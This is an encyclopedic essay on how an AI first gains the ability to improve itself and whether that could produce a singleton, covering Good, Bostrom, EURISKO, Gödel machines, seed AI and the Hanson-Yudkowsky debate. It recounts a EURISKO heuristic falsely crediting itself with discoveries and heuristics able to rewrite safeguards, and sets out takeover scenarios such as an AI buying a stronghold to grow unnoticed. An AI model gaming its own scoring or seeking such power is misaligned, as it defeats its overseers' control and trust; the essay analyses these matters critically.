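# Whether an AI must gain new abilities before it can improve itself, and what this means for the singleton scenario

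## The question: where the first ability to improve comes from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves its own ability to make further improvements. Since the late 1950s, some writers have expected this process, once started, to take a machine far beyond human ability in a short time. Several have also argued that the machine, or whoever controlled it, could end up in charge of the world. Two recurring questions in the debate are how an AI that cannot yet do useful AI research becomes able to do it, and whether the first project to achieve this can leave everyone else behind.

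The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

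Good's definition assumes the ability in dispute. He starts with a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity, including AI research. Given that starting point, it is hard to dispute that the machine could design better machines than its builders could, but the argument skips the hard part, which is how a machine would first gain that ability. Improvement at every step also does not guarantee an explosion. A series of machines with abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on keeps improving but never reaches 2. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink in this way, and the definition does not guarantee them.

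In Good's account, people build and teach the first machine. He expected it to be a large artificial neural network. Engineers would work out its design through speculation, theory and experiment, and an instructor would train it by reward and punishment, much as one brings up a child. Good had already set out the order of events in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would aim first at the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more for a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The machine would therefore first learn about machine design from people. Good thought it unlikely that machine intelligence had a ceiling, but he allowed that one might hold until specially bred human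 geniuses worked on the problem.

In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before the end of the century. Both dates passed without one. The delay came in the work that he takes for granted in his argument.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) required only that the first machine be "good enough" to work on a better one. He left "good enough" undefined, but it is a weaker requirement than surpassing people at everything, which he set at other times. *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis by Chalmers (2010), credits Good with the basic argument but rests it on a different assumption. According to a critical reply by Prinz (2013), Chalmers assumes that the method behind the original AI will be extendable, so people can develop it further to get intelligence beyond that of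 ordinary human brains. A report in The New Atlantis, an American magazine, on a talk by Chalmers gives the least demanding version, in which the starting intelligence need not be very smart, so long as it can create an intelligence smarter than itself. Emulating a human brain in software would not be enough, presumably because a faithful copy doesn't show how to make anything better than the original. Chalmers considered simulated evolution the most plausible route.

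A machine needs some particular ability, not universal genius, to begin improving itself. We still have to explain where that ability comes from.

### What gets better when a system improves itself

Suppose a program builds a school timetable by starting from a random arrangement of lessons, swapping a few at a time, and keeping each change that reduces the number of clashes. It also adjusts its own search by periodically testing small and large swaps and adopting whichever size removes more clashes per second. It then produces good timetables sooner, so it has become better at its task.

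The part of the program that tries out swap sizes is its improvement procedure, the method by which a system searches for and tests changes to itself. Short trials misjudge which swap size works best and long ones waste time, so if the program can adjust this part too, it can vary the length of its trials and keep whichever length leads to the best choices. It has then improved its improvement procedure without any knowledge of teachers, classrooms or computer science. But it has no way to detect that timetabling resembles map colouring, for which mathematicians have better methods, and it could not write a new program to use those methods. Once it has found the best swap size and trial length, it has nothing left to adjust.

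The program lacks the skill of the person who wrote it. That person can ask why the search is slow, devise a different algorithm, write it and test it. Applied to AI systems in general, this skill is AI research ability, and it can grow without self-improvement. For example, developers might train a model to become an excellent research assistant and then use its ideas only on other machines. Recursive self-improvement on the scale that Good had in mind requires research ability combined with an improvement procedure, so that the system's research changes the system and the change makes the next round of research better.

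In 1959, Good defined an organisation with an aim as learning if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method of modification a "procedure of type II", and learning of type II modifies that method in turn. He also raised a problem that is still not fully solved, which is how a machine can recognise that it has improved. A program that sorts points into clusters can use a formula to measure how well it has separated them and reward itself accordingly, but Good knew of no easy criterion for more general material. Telling a real improvement from an apparent one is itself an ability that a machine may lack.

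### The bootstrapping step

The bootstrapping step is the passage from an AI too weak to improve itself usefully to one that can, including the gain of any abilities this takes. A little notation shows why it deserves separate treatment. Let *a* stand for a system's ability at AI research, and let *g*(*a*) be the gain in that ability from one round of the system's own work on itself. After the round its ability is

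*a* + *g*(*a*).

Suppose that *g*(*a*) is zero whenever *a* lies below some level *a*\*. A system that starts below *a*\* then stays where it is for ever, however steeply *g* rises above that level. Something else has to lift it. With *h* for the gain that outside help brings in each round, the new ability is

*a* + *h* + *g*(*a*),

and until the system reaches *a*\*, *h* does all the lifting. Good's definition of 1965 places the machine above *a*\* from the start.

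A sharp threshold is a simplification. A weak system may contribute a little to its own improvement, as present-day AI does to AI research, and the bootstrapping step is then a period in which most of the improvement comes from outside help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work replaces its developers' work as the main source of its progress.

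Human developers are one of three obvious sources of an AI's first ability to improve itself. As Good expected, they can supply the missing abilities by writing the algorithms, choosing the training and judging the results until the machine can do these things for itself.

The system can also learn the abilities it lacks through a process much weaker than research, such as reinforcement learning or simulated evolution. Neither requires any understanding of AI, but both need a great many trials and a reliable test of success. People usually provide the test, so this method seldom works entirely without them. Good made a related point when he contrasted natural evolution, which he called wasteful and blind, with artificial selection, which people can steer intelligently.

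Finally, the system or its owner can buy the abilities by hiring researchers, licensing another company's model or paying for specialised tools. Good suggested something similar in response to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". But equipment is not the same as skill, and a buyer needs money, a willing seller and enough judgement to choose well. An AI that is poor at research might still earn money at something else and spend it on research it cannot do.

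How a project gets its first ability to improve also affects the race between projects. Researchers who supply an ability to one project can change employers, and a company that sells a tool to one customer will usually sell it to others. An ability that a system has learned by a private process, from private data, is easier to keep from rivals. So a project that relies on hired researchers or purchased tools to begin self-improvement may have several rivals close behind it.

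### What a singleton is

Bostrom introduced the term singleton for the argument's final outcome. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

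A superintelligent machine is one of several forms of singleton that Bostrom lists. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be one, as could a human mind that was copied into a computer and enhanced, if it took over the world. Bostrom even counts a shared moral code, if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world and its followers rewarded one another for following it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. In an early mailing-list message, when he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom (1998) had already noted that a singleton need not have one mind and might contain many independent human ones. In his later account, all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and they can be good, bad or neutral.

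A singleton therefore does not require anyone to win a race, and Good imagined one forming by merger. In his 1962 essay, he wanted there eventually to be only one of his machines, under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons, which has nothing to do with self-improving machines, was the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies.

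Most writers on AI worry about a narrower scenario, in which one project gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's later term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The fastest way to such a lead would be a local takeoff, in which one project grows from a tiny share of the world's resources to world-dominating power. Participants in the Yudkowsky-Hanson debate, which began in 2008, called this "foom". The alternative is a gradual path through many intermediate AI systems, each somewhat better than the last and each used in the economy.

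In a 1959 lecture, Good gave an early reason to expect the abrupt version. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and he inferred that the transition from a world without good machines to one with many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Customers have since bought and used AI systems that fall well short of his ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his premise. This removes one reason to expect a local takeoff, but the last stretch of progress towards such a machine could still be fast.

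### From self-improvement to a singleton, premise by premise

The argument that self-improvement leads to a singleton needs all of the following.

1. A project obtains an AI that can do useful AI research.
2. The AI applies this research to itself, and the results raise its ability to do more.
3. The gains stay large enough, for long enough, to carry the AI far beyond human researchers.
4. The project's lead grows faster than spillover can close it. (Spillover is the part of one project's improvements that others obtain by purchase, copying, publication or staff moves.)
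5. The AI turns its research ability into the other abilities that power requires.
6. With those abilities the AI or its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage, although the project began with a tiny share of the world's resources.
7. The holder uses that advantage to stop every rival, and goes on doing so.

Evidence that AI systems are starting to improve themselves bears on the first three premises but has almost no bearing on the others. One can accept that machines will improve themselves to an extraordinary degree and still expect a world of many powers, because rivals keep pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about a different chain, which ends in human extinction or disempowerment, arguing that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each of the seven premises had an 80 per cent chance of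 being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 per cent. The last premise also concerns aims as much as abilities. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead "could" prevent others from catching up, but whether it would try depends on what it, or its owner, wants.

The system may lack abilities at two points. Before the self-improvement loop starts, it may lack research skill, which the bootstrapping step has to supply. After the loop has run, a system that improved only through AI research may be excellent at designing AI but still poor at strategy, persuasion or physical engineering. Good's definition also obscures this second gap, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity would already excel at strategy.

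The AI could try to close the later gap by the same means as the earlier one. It might design a successor and train it in the missing skill, learn by trial and error, or hire people. Research ability should help with all of these, and those who expect a local takeoff think it would help enormously. But there is some reason to doubt that the AI would gain the skill quickly. A program can test a new algorithm inside a computer in minutes or days, but practicing persuasion requires people to persuade, and a new machine tool has to cut metal before anyone knows that it works. An editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay added a note suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and that human scientists might have clues from experience that no one could translate into machine language. The editor's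 example was psychical research, which now looks like a poor choice, but the worry does not depend on it. If the missing skills need slow contact with the world outside the computer, other people and projects have more time to notice and respond.

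## Early self-improving programs and the charge of circularity, 1976 to 2010

The first programs that tried to improve their own methods ran entirely inside a computer, so slow interaction with the outside world did not limit them. They still stopped improving, and much of the later debate was about whether every such program would.

### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, finished AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, and some 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. AM kept a record for each concept, with a definition, some examples and a score for how interesting the concept was. The definition was a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example. AM took the top task from a list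 ordered by priority and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled in records, created new concepts and added more tasks.

One line of discovery began with the test for whether two lists are equal. AM tried the test on random pairs of lists, and almost none passed. One of its heuristics was to loosen any definition that has very few examples, so AM deleted the part of the test that compares the lists item by item. The remaining code checked only whether the lists had the same length, which gave AM something close to the concept of number. Later, when AM had a function that finds the divisors of a number, it used another heuristic, which was to look at a function's extreme cases. These included the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM later conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, though it could not prove this or anything else.

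Most of AM's later concepts were dull. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its existing heuristics were about sets and worked poorly for numbers. Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, but AM had no way to turn its own experience into new heuristics.

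Lenat's remedy was to make heuristics another subject for the program to study. *EURISKO* describes the successor program, in which each heuristic had its own record, with separate entries for conditions, actions and worth. Heuristics could therefore operate on other heuristics as they did on sets or numbers. One rule was to make specialised versions of any rule that was occasionally very useful but usually a waste of time, and this rule could be applied to itself. So EURISKO could change its own improvement procedure by writing new rules, whereas the timetabling program could adjust only a swap size and a trial length.

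EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament for Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and then fight with them. According to the journalist George Johnson, it easily won in 1981 with a fleet designed on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". The fleet relied on large numbers of slow, heavily armoured ships. EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand. EURISKO had fought simulated battles overnight, and in the mornings Lenat reviewed the results and removed bad rules. He put the credit for the victory at about 60 per cent his own and 40 per cent EURISKO's, and added that neither could have won alone. On that estimate, the outside help, *h*, was larger than the system's own contribution, *g*(*a*).

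Two faults show how hard it was for EURISKO to recognise an improvement, the problem Good had raised in 1959. Lenat and Brown recounted that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, though at first no one could see what it did so well. Whenever EURISKO produced a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could alter any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat wrote into it, he eventually had to put a small part of the program out of their reach. Another heuristic recommended deleting all heuristics that the machine had written, and by luck it was itself one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

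### Why the rewriting stalled

Lenat and Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the language in which Lenat wrote it. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the Lisp code for a useful mathematical concept often gives another useful concept. For example, deleting one clause from the test for equal lists left a test for equal length. Heuristics have no such tie to Lisp, and when Lenat made the same small changes to the code of a good heuristic, the result was almost always useless or worse. EURISKO made progress only after he designed a new language for heuristics, with dozens of separate entries for each rule, in which small changes usually made sense.

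EURISKO could search among variations on a rule, but it could not invent a notation in which variations were worth searching. A person had supplied that ability, which mattered most, and each new field would probably need another such notation. Programs like EURISKO also enlarge their own task, since every new concept can be combined with others, and without better guidance they soon have too many combinations to search.

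The evidence is limited. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because no one had run follow-up studies to show which parts of the program produced which behaviour. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. He credited Lenat for returning to the problem at all, since AI projects usually ended with a handful of examples.

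Even so, AM and EURISKO suggest that a single threshold is too simple. A system that does not improve below some level *a*\* but improves freely above it needs outside help only once. AM, however, improved from the start and then stopped. For such a system, *g*(*a*) starts above zero and falls to zero at a higher level. The system then needs more outside help to cross the next gap, and there may be many gaps.

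Lenat decided that his programs had known too little. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, in a form that computers can use. He expected machines to learn well only when they already knew a great deal, because people usually learn new things by relating them to familiar ones. Cyc grew to millions of statements over the following decades but did not start a loop of self-improvement. A large store of hand-written knowledge was therefore not enough, though Lenat may still have been right that his programs knew too little, since Cyc's store might have been too small or of the wrong kind.

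### The Gödel machine

EURISKO judged a change by its results, and its scores could be misleading. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design without this weakness. His machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about itself.

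The machine starts with two programs. One deals with its surroundings and can be mediocre, since any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will do. The other searches for proofs. The designer also chooses a measure of success, called utility, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*),

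where *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time step and *T* is the machine's last step. The proof searcher keeps generating candidate programs and attempted proofs until it has proved, for some candidate, that

*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the present software).

The machine then switches. The new program can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this inequality, the value of waiting, includes any better rewrite the machine would find later, because a machine that keeps its present software also keeps searching. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 units of reward, while a longer search would lose 1 unit but find a rewrite that adds 8. Waiting is then worth 7 units, so the machine cannot prove that it should adopt the first rewrite, and it keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber called every switch globally optimal, relative to the machine's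 resources and initial search strategy.

People have to give the initial proof searcher a good deal of ability and knowledge before the machine can make its first improvement. Its axioms have to describe the machine's initial code and its hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory. Other axioms assign costs to computations and rewards to events, and restrict how the environment can respond to what the machine does. The searcher has to apply the rules of logic, arithmetic and probability to all of these without error, and Schmidhuber gave it six proof-building instructions that make it impossible to insert a false theorem. It also has to write programs that generate proofs and run them in a systematic order.

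A Gödel machine needs no insight into AI research at the start, but it can already verify an improvement with certainty. Finding one, however, can take very long. Schmidhuber proved that his searcher has the best possible order of complexity, but this measure ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. In a simple version of such a search, a program *n* bits long receives 1/2ⁿ of the running time, so a proof-generating program of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ times as long as it would on its own. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof that justifies the replacement.

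Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. He added that these limits should not worry anyone, since if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers improve software every day without such proofs, by testing changes, keeping those that seem to work and withdrawing those that cause trouble. Without a proof, a Gödel machine would leave its code unchanged. Schmidhuber's theorems show that unlimited self-rewriting is mathematically coherent, but they give no reason to think a machine could start improving itself this way in practice.

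### Seed AI

Yudkowsky, who later debated Hanson on local takeoff, coined the term "seed AI" for a system designed to grow by improving itself. *Seed AI*, an entry on the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, defines it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. The entry adds that the first version would probably have minimal intelligence, and that success would depend on adequate starting conditions. This description makes bootstrapping sound as if it requires only the right initial program and enough time.

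Yudkowsky's own plan required much more work from programmers. He set out three stages in a 2001 mailing-list message, *Milestones for GISAI*. GISAI stands for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the title of his longer design document.

1. The project tries to reach general intelligence. The system already modifies itself, but without understanding what it changes.
2. The system begins to use general intelligence on itself. It comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code.
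3. The system brings its skills up to human level, above all its skill at design, or obtains more computing hardware, and continues from there to superhuman intelligence.

In the first stage, the programmers must make most of the important contributions, but their share shrinks as the system comes to understand its own design. Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" only for a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and continues until the system is well past human intelligence. He stressed that it need not begin when an AI first changes its own code, or even when it completes the second stage. His hard takeoff therefore starts after the bootstrapping step, and he did not assume a superhuman machine at the beginning.

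He also proposed a design for this self-improving mind, with five levels of organisation, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would write the lower levels, and the system would learn its concepts and combine them into thoughts. One of the modalities could be for code. People have a large area of the brain for vision and nothing comparable for reading programs, so an AI with a sense for code might become a good programmer while it was still poor at other kinds of thinking. If that is right, an AI could begin repeatedly improving itself well before it matched people in overall ability.

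In a 2002 reply on the same mailing list, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an already powerful outside process improves the system without becoming more powerful itself over the period. Natural selection improved the human brain in this way, and better brains did not make natural selection more powerful. In the strong kind, the system uses its own growing intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky inferred that steady growth in the past is a poor guide to strong self-improvement, which could be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

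No one built a seed AI to this plan. The description of the three stages doesn't include how much understanding a system needs before its own changes are better than its programmers' changes. EURISKO had changed its own methods in ways that resemble Yudkowsky's first stage, but it stopped finding useful changes.

### Hall's charge of circularity

In *Engineering Utopia*, a workshop paper for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall called many stories of an overnight takeoff circular. In these stories, the machine seems to start with the superhuman ability that the takeoff is supposed to produce. To redesign its software, its chips and the factories that make them in one night, an AI would already have to outdo thousands of specialists at their own jobs.

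The charge of circularity applies to Good's 1965 argument, which begins with a machine that surpasses everyone. It applies less to Yudkowsky's three stages, in which programmers do most of the early work. But it is still relevant to how fast the third stage could go, because a system that has only just reached human skill at design has no obvious way to do centuries of engineering overnight.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examined what many AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could keep improving itself without bound. Decades of attempts had stalled at a disappointingly low level, and Hall considered AM and EURISKO the ones that had come closest. He did not think unlimited self-improvement was impossible, and he asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can achieve it.

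Some of the evidence against universality comes from chimpanzees, which can learn but could not build even a chimpanzee-level AI in any amount of time. People do not improve themselves explosively either, and their understanding of the world is settled by adulthood. Another objection is that every learner fast enough to be useful has to favour some kinds of answer over others, and this bias will eventually trap it at a point where no small change helps.

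Hall replied mainly by pointing to the scientific community. Each scientist has limited time and memory and some fixed ideas, but the community keeps learning because others try different ideas and some turn out to be right. If people can build an AI as able as a scientist, they can build a community of such AIs, and Hall saw no upper bound on what that community could learn. The argument is good evidence against a low ceiling on what a group can learn, but weaker evidence that it can learn quickly, since science has relied on centuries of experiments as well as thought.

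Hall concluded that people would have to push human-level AIs up to the level of research scientists, and create a community of them, before unlimited feedback could begin. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many writers imagined. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, better hardware would run the same software 1,000 times as fast as a person, and the AI could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But he wondered whether a fast AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself exponentially.

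To support his argument, Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed branches of AI. But programming has since become one of the first skilled jobs that language models do well. Yudkowsky's guess that an AI might be unusually good with code now looks more accurate.

Hall had also argued in his book *Beyond AI* that the first AI computer scientist would add only one more scientist to a field that already had many. Tyler replied in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that a project can copy an AI once it has matured, which it cannot do with a person. This matters for the singleton scenario because a single project could own Hall's whole community of scientists if its members were all copies of one program in one company's data centre, rather than people spread across many institutions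 and countries. The copies would also share the same biases, so they might lack the variety that Hall's argument depends on.

### Buying the missing abilities

Hall also gave an economic argument against an AI that improves everything about itself. In the passage of *Engineering Utopia* that Tyler quotes, he wrote that an AI with no special talent for hardware should do whatever it does best, perhaps software, and trade the results for better chips. The AI might improve at making chips, "but so will Intel". He thought the AI would always be better off buying them.

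This is the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds even when the AI is better than its suppliers at everything. Suppose that in a month an AI can make 12 units of progress in software or 6 in chips, while a chip company can make 2 in software or 4 in chips. If the AI works alone and wants 4 units of chips, it spends two thirds of the month on them and has time for only 4 units of software. If it spends the whole month on software and trades 4 of those units to the company for 4 units of chips, it ends up with 8 units of software and the same chips. The company gains too, because it gets 4 units of software when its own staff could have made only 2.

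The argument is weaker if the AI can produce far more than the company in the example, which can sell only 4 units a month. If the AI could make 600, the trade would still be worth having, but it would hardly affect the AI's progress. Tyler made a similar objection. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would start by trading for its hardware, but thought it might lose patience with Intel's pace, particularly if regulators blocked a partnership, and overtake Intel with its own chips. Hall's "always" therefore assumes that the AI does not pull far ahead of its suppliers, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

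Hall also argued that an AI would have to pay for its own upkeep and could spend only a small share of its resources on improving itself. Tyler answered that a small share of a very large income is still an enormous research budget. Both points can be right at different times, because an AI would improve slowly while its earnings were modest but might improve faster once it was rich.

Trade makes it harder for an AI to build a lead that rivals cannot close, because the AI has to sell something valuable to buy what it lacks. In the example, the company gets better software from the exchange. An AI that sells only finished products would give away less than one that sells its methods, but some spillover is hard to avoid.

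The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed with much of this but did not draw Hall's reassuring conclusion. In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel (2014) considered a five-minute takeoff pretty unlikely, partly because people watching a subhuman system would probably notice if it began ordering a lot of new hardware. He expected a "semihard takeoff", in which the rise from slightly below human level to massive superhuman intelligence would take a few years and involve many people and institutions. He pointed out that taking five years to go from toddler to adult level and another five to reach superhuman level would still be extremely sudden by the standards of human history.

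In Goertzel's main scenario, an AI of about human level makes a fortune on the financial markets and uses it to buy a stronghold in a small country, such as Azerbaijan, whose leaders accept its money. The AI pays and educates people to work for it while it does research on its own intelligence. Goertzel doubted that the United States would attack the country, because it threatens no one, gets rich and perhaps acquires nuclear weapons. The AI can therefore take its time. It buys most of what it lacks, as Hall recommended, but may still end up stronger than everyone else.

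Goertzel did not explain why only one AI would get rich in this scenario. Other human-level AIs would presumably trade on the same markets, and their competition would reduce the easy profits. He worried more about an earlier stage, when an AI would still need human cooperation and might strike bargains with people who meant to harm others.

### Chalmers's extendible methods

Chalmers described how AI could surpass human intelligence without assuming that it starts with superhuman ability. He called a machine at least as intelligent as a person "AI", and one more intelligent than any person "AI+". His "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent people as they are beyond a mouse. He argued for the step from AI to AI+ using three premises.

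1. If people produce AI, they will do so by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If they have an extendible method, they will soon have the capacity to extend it.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.

AI will therefore lead to AI+ soon afterwards, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. This answers the charge of circularity, because the people who have just used the method to build a machine at their own level can improve the method and use it again. The machine could help, since an AI with ordinary human research ability could learn the method as a new employee would, but the argument does not require it to do better than its builders.

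The first premise needs an argument, because parents produce human-level intelligence all the time by a method they can't easily extend. Programming and machine learning are better candidates for an extendible method, since people have usually been able to improve their results with more work, data or computing power. Much depends on what counts as "easily". If every improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the last, the method is extendible in principle, but people may soon be unable to pay for the next one.

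Chalmers relied on his proportionality thesis for the step from AI+ to AI++. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is somewhat better than people can then design one that is better again by at least as large a margin, and so on. Without the thesis, the gains could shrink until progress levelled off, and whether the machines ever reached AI++ would depend on the size of the first gain and how fast later gains shrank.

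Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. He argued that their design abilities differed fairly little in absolute terms, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. The example makes the thesis plausible near human level. However, Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered, and he depended on colleagues, earlier mathematicians and the engineers who built the machines. The example provides little evidence about returns to intelligence far above the human range.

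### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this part of the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He takes the hypothesis to require that the intelligence of self-improving machines grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its supporters have not offered strong enough evidence for it.

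Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip, as Moore's law describes, now takes about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a fifth of the time in a research project is spent on steps that a machine cannot speed up, making everything else instantaneous makes the project only five times faster. And in areas such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

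The last of these points depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, an advantage of 400 points gives odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. No one knows which scale is right for intelligence, which is as much a problem for Chalmers's use of "proportionate" as for Thorstad's reply.

The figures for Moore's law also leave more room for an explosion than they seem to. If chips doubled every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. A chip with twice the capacity could run roughly twice as many AI researchers, whereas the number of human researchers does not double when chips improve. AI research effort would then grow much faster than the difficulty of the problem, and diminishing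 returns would not prevent acceleration. They would prevent it if each improvement added less research effort than the next one required. Thorstad's case is most secure on bottlenecks such as chip factories, which take years to build however many researchers are available to design their products.

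## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world, 2008 to 2013

A project that has to wait for a new chip factory usually waits alongside its rivals, because they all buy from the same few suppliers. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, argued about whether any project could escape this kind of dependence and pull ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of their 2011 live debate at Jane Street, a trading firm.

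Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools forms a loop in which each one helps to improve the next. UberTool believes it has found an unusually good loop and plans to spend millions on it. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own tool developers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists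 and to say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He thought that such loops usually run out of gains quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. His laboratory pursued this strategy, which he called bootstrapping, for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, decades before most people used them. But the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

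Hanson explained this by arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that the small insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. On this account, secrecy would hurt UberTool, because a company that hides its tools loses the improvements outsiders would have made.

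Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, while the brain did the hard part through processes that no one could see or alter. If writers spend only a tenth as much effort fighting with a typewriter as Engelbart supposed, an expected improvement of 20 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also took most of its technology from outside. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent. Yudkowsky allowed that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

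Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had made office workers only 10 per cent more productive. He also asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive, when many inventions had widened the range of things that people could deliberately improve. Yudkowsky answered that only the productivity that went into making better tools was relevant. No one had measured this for Engelbart's laboratory. Its failure fits both men's explanations, but its loss of funding could also account for it. Engelbart's case shows that a head start and good tools for building better tools are not enough to outrun the world, but it is weak evidence about a tool that can do the thinking itself.

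### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson based his positive case on the economics of growth. He saw long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, the last three with the first humans, farming and industry. He expected another jump, after which the economy might double every week to month, though he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He therefore expected very fast change but did not expect one project to control it.

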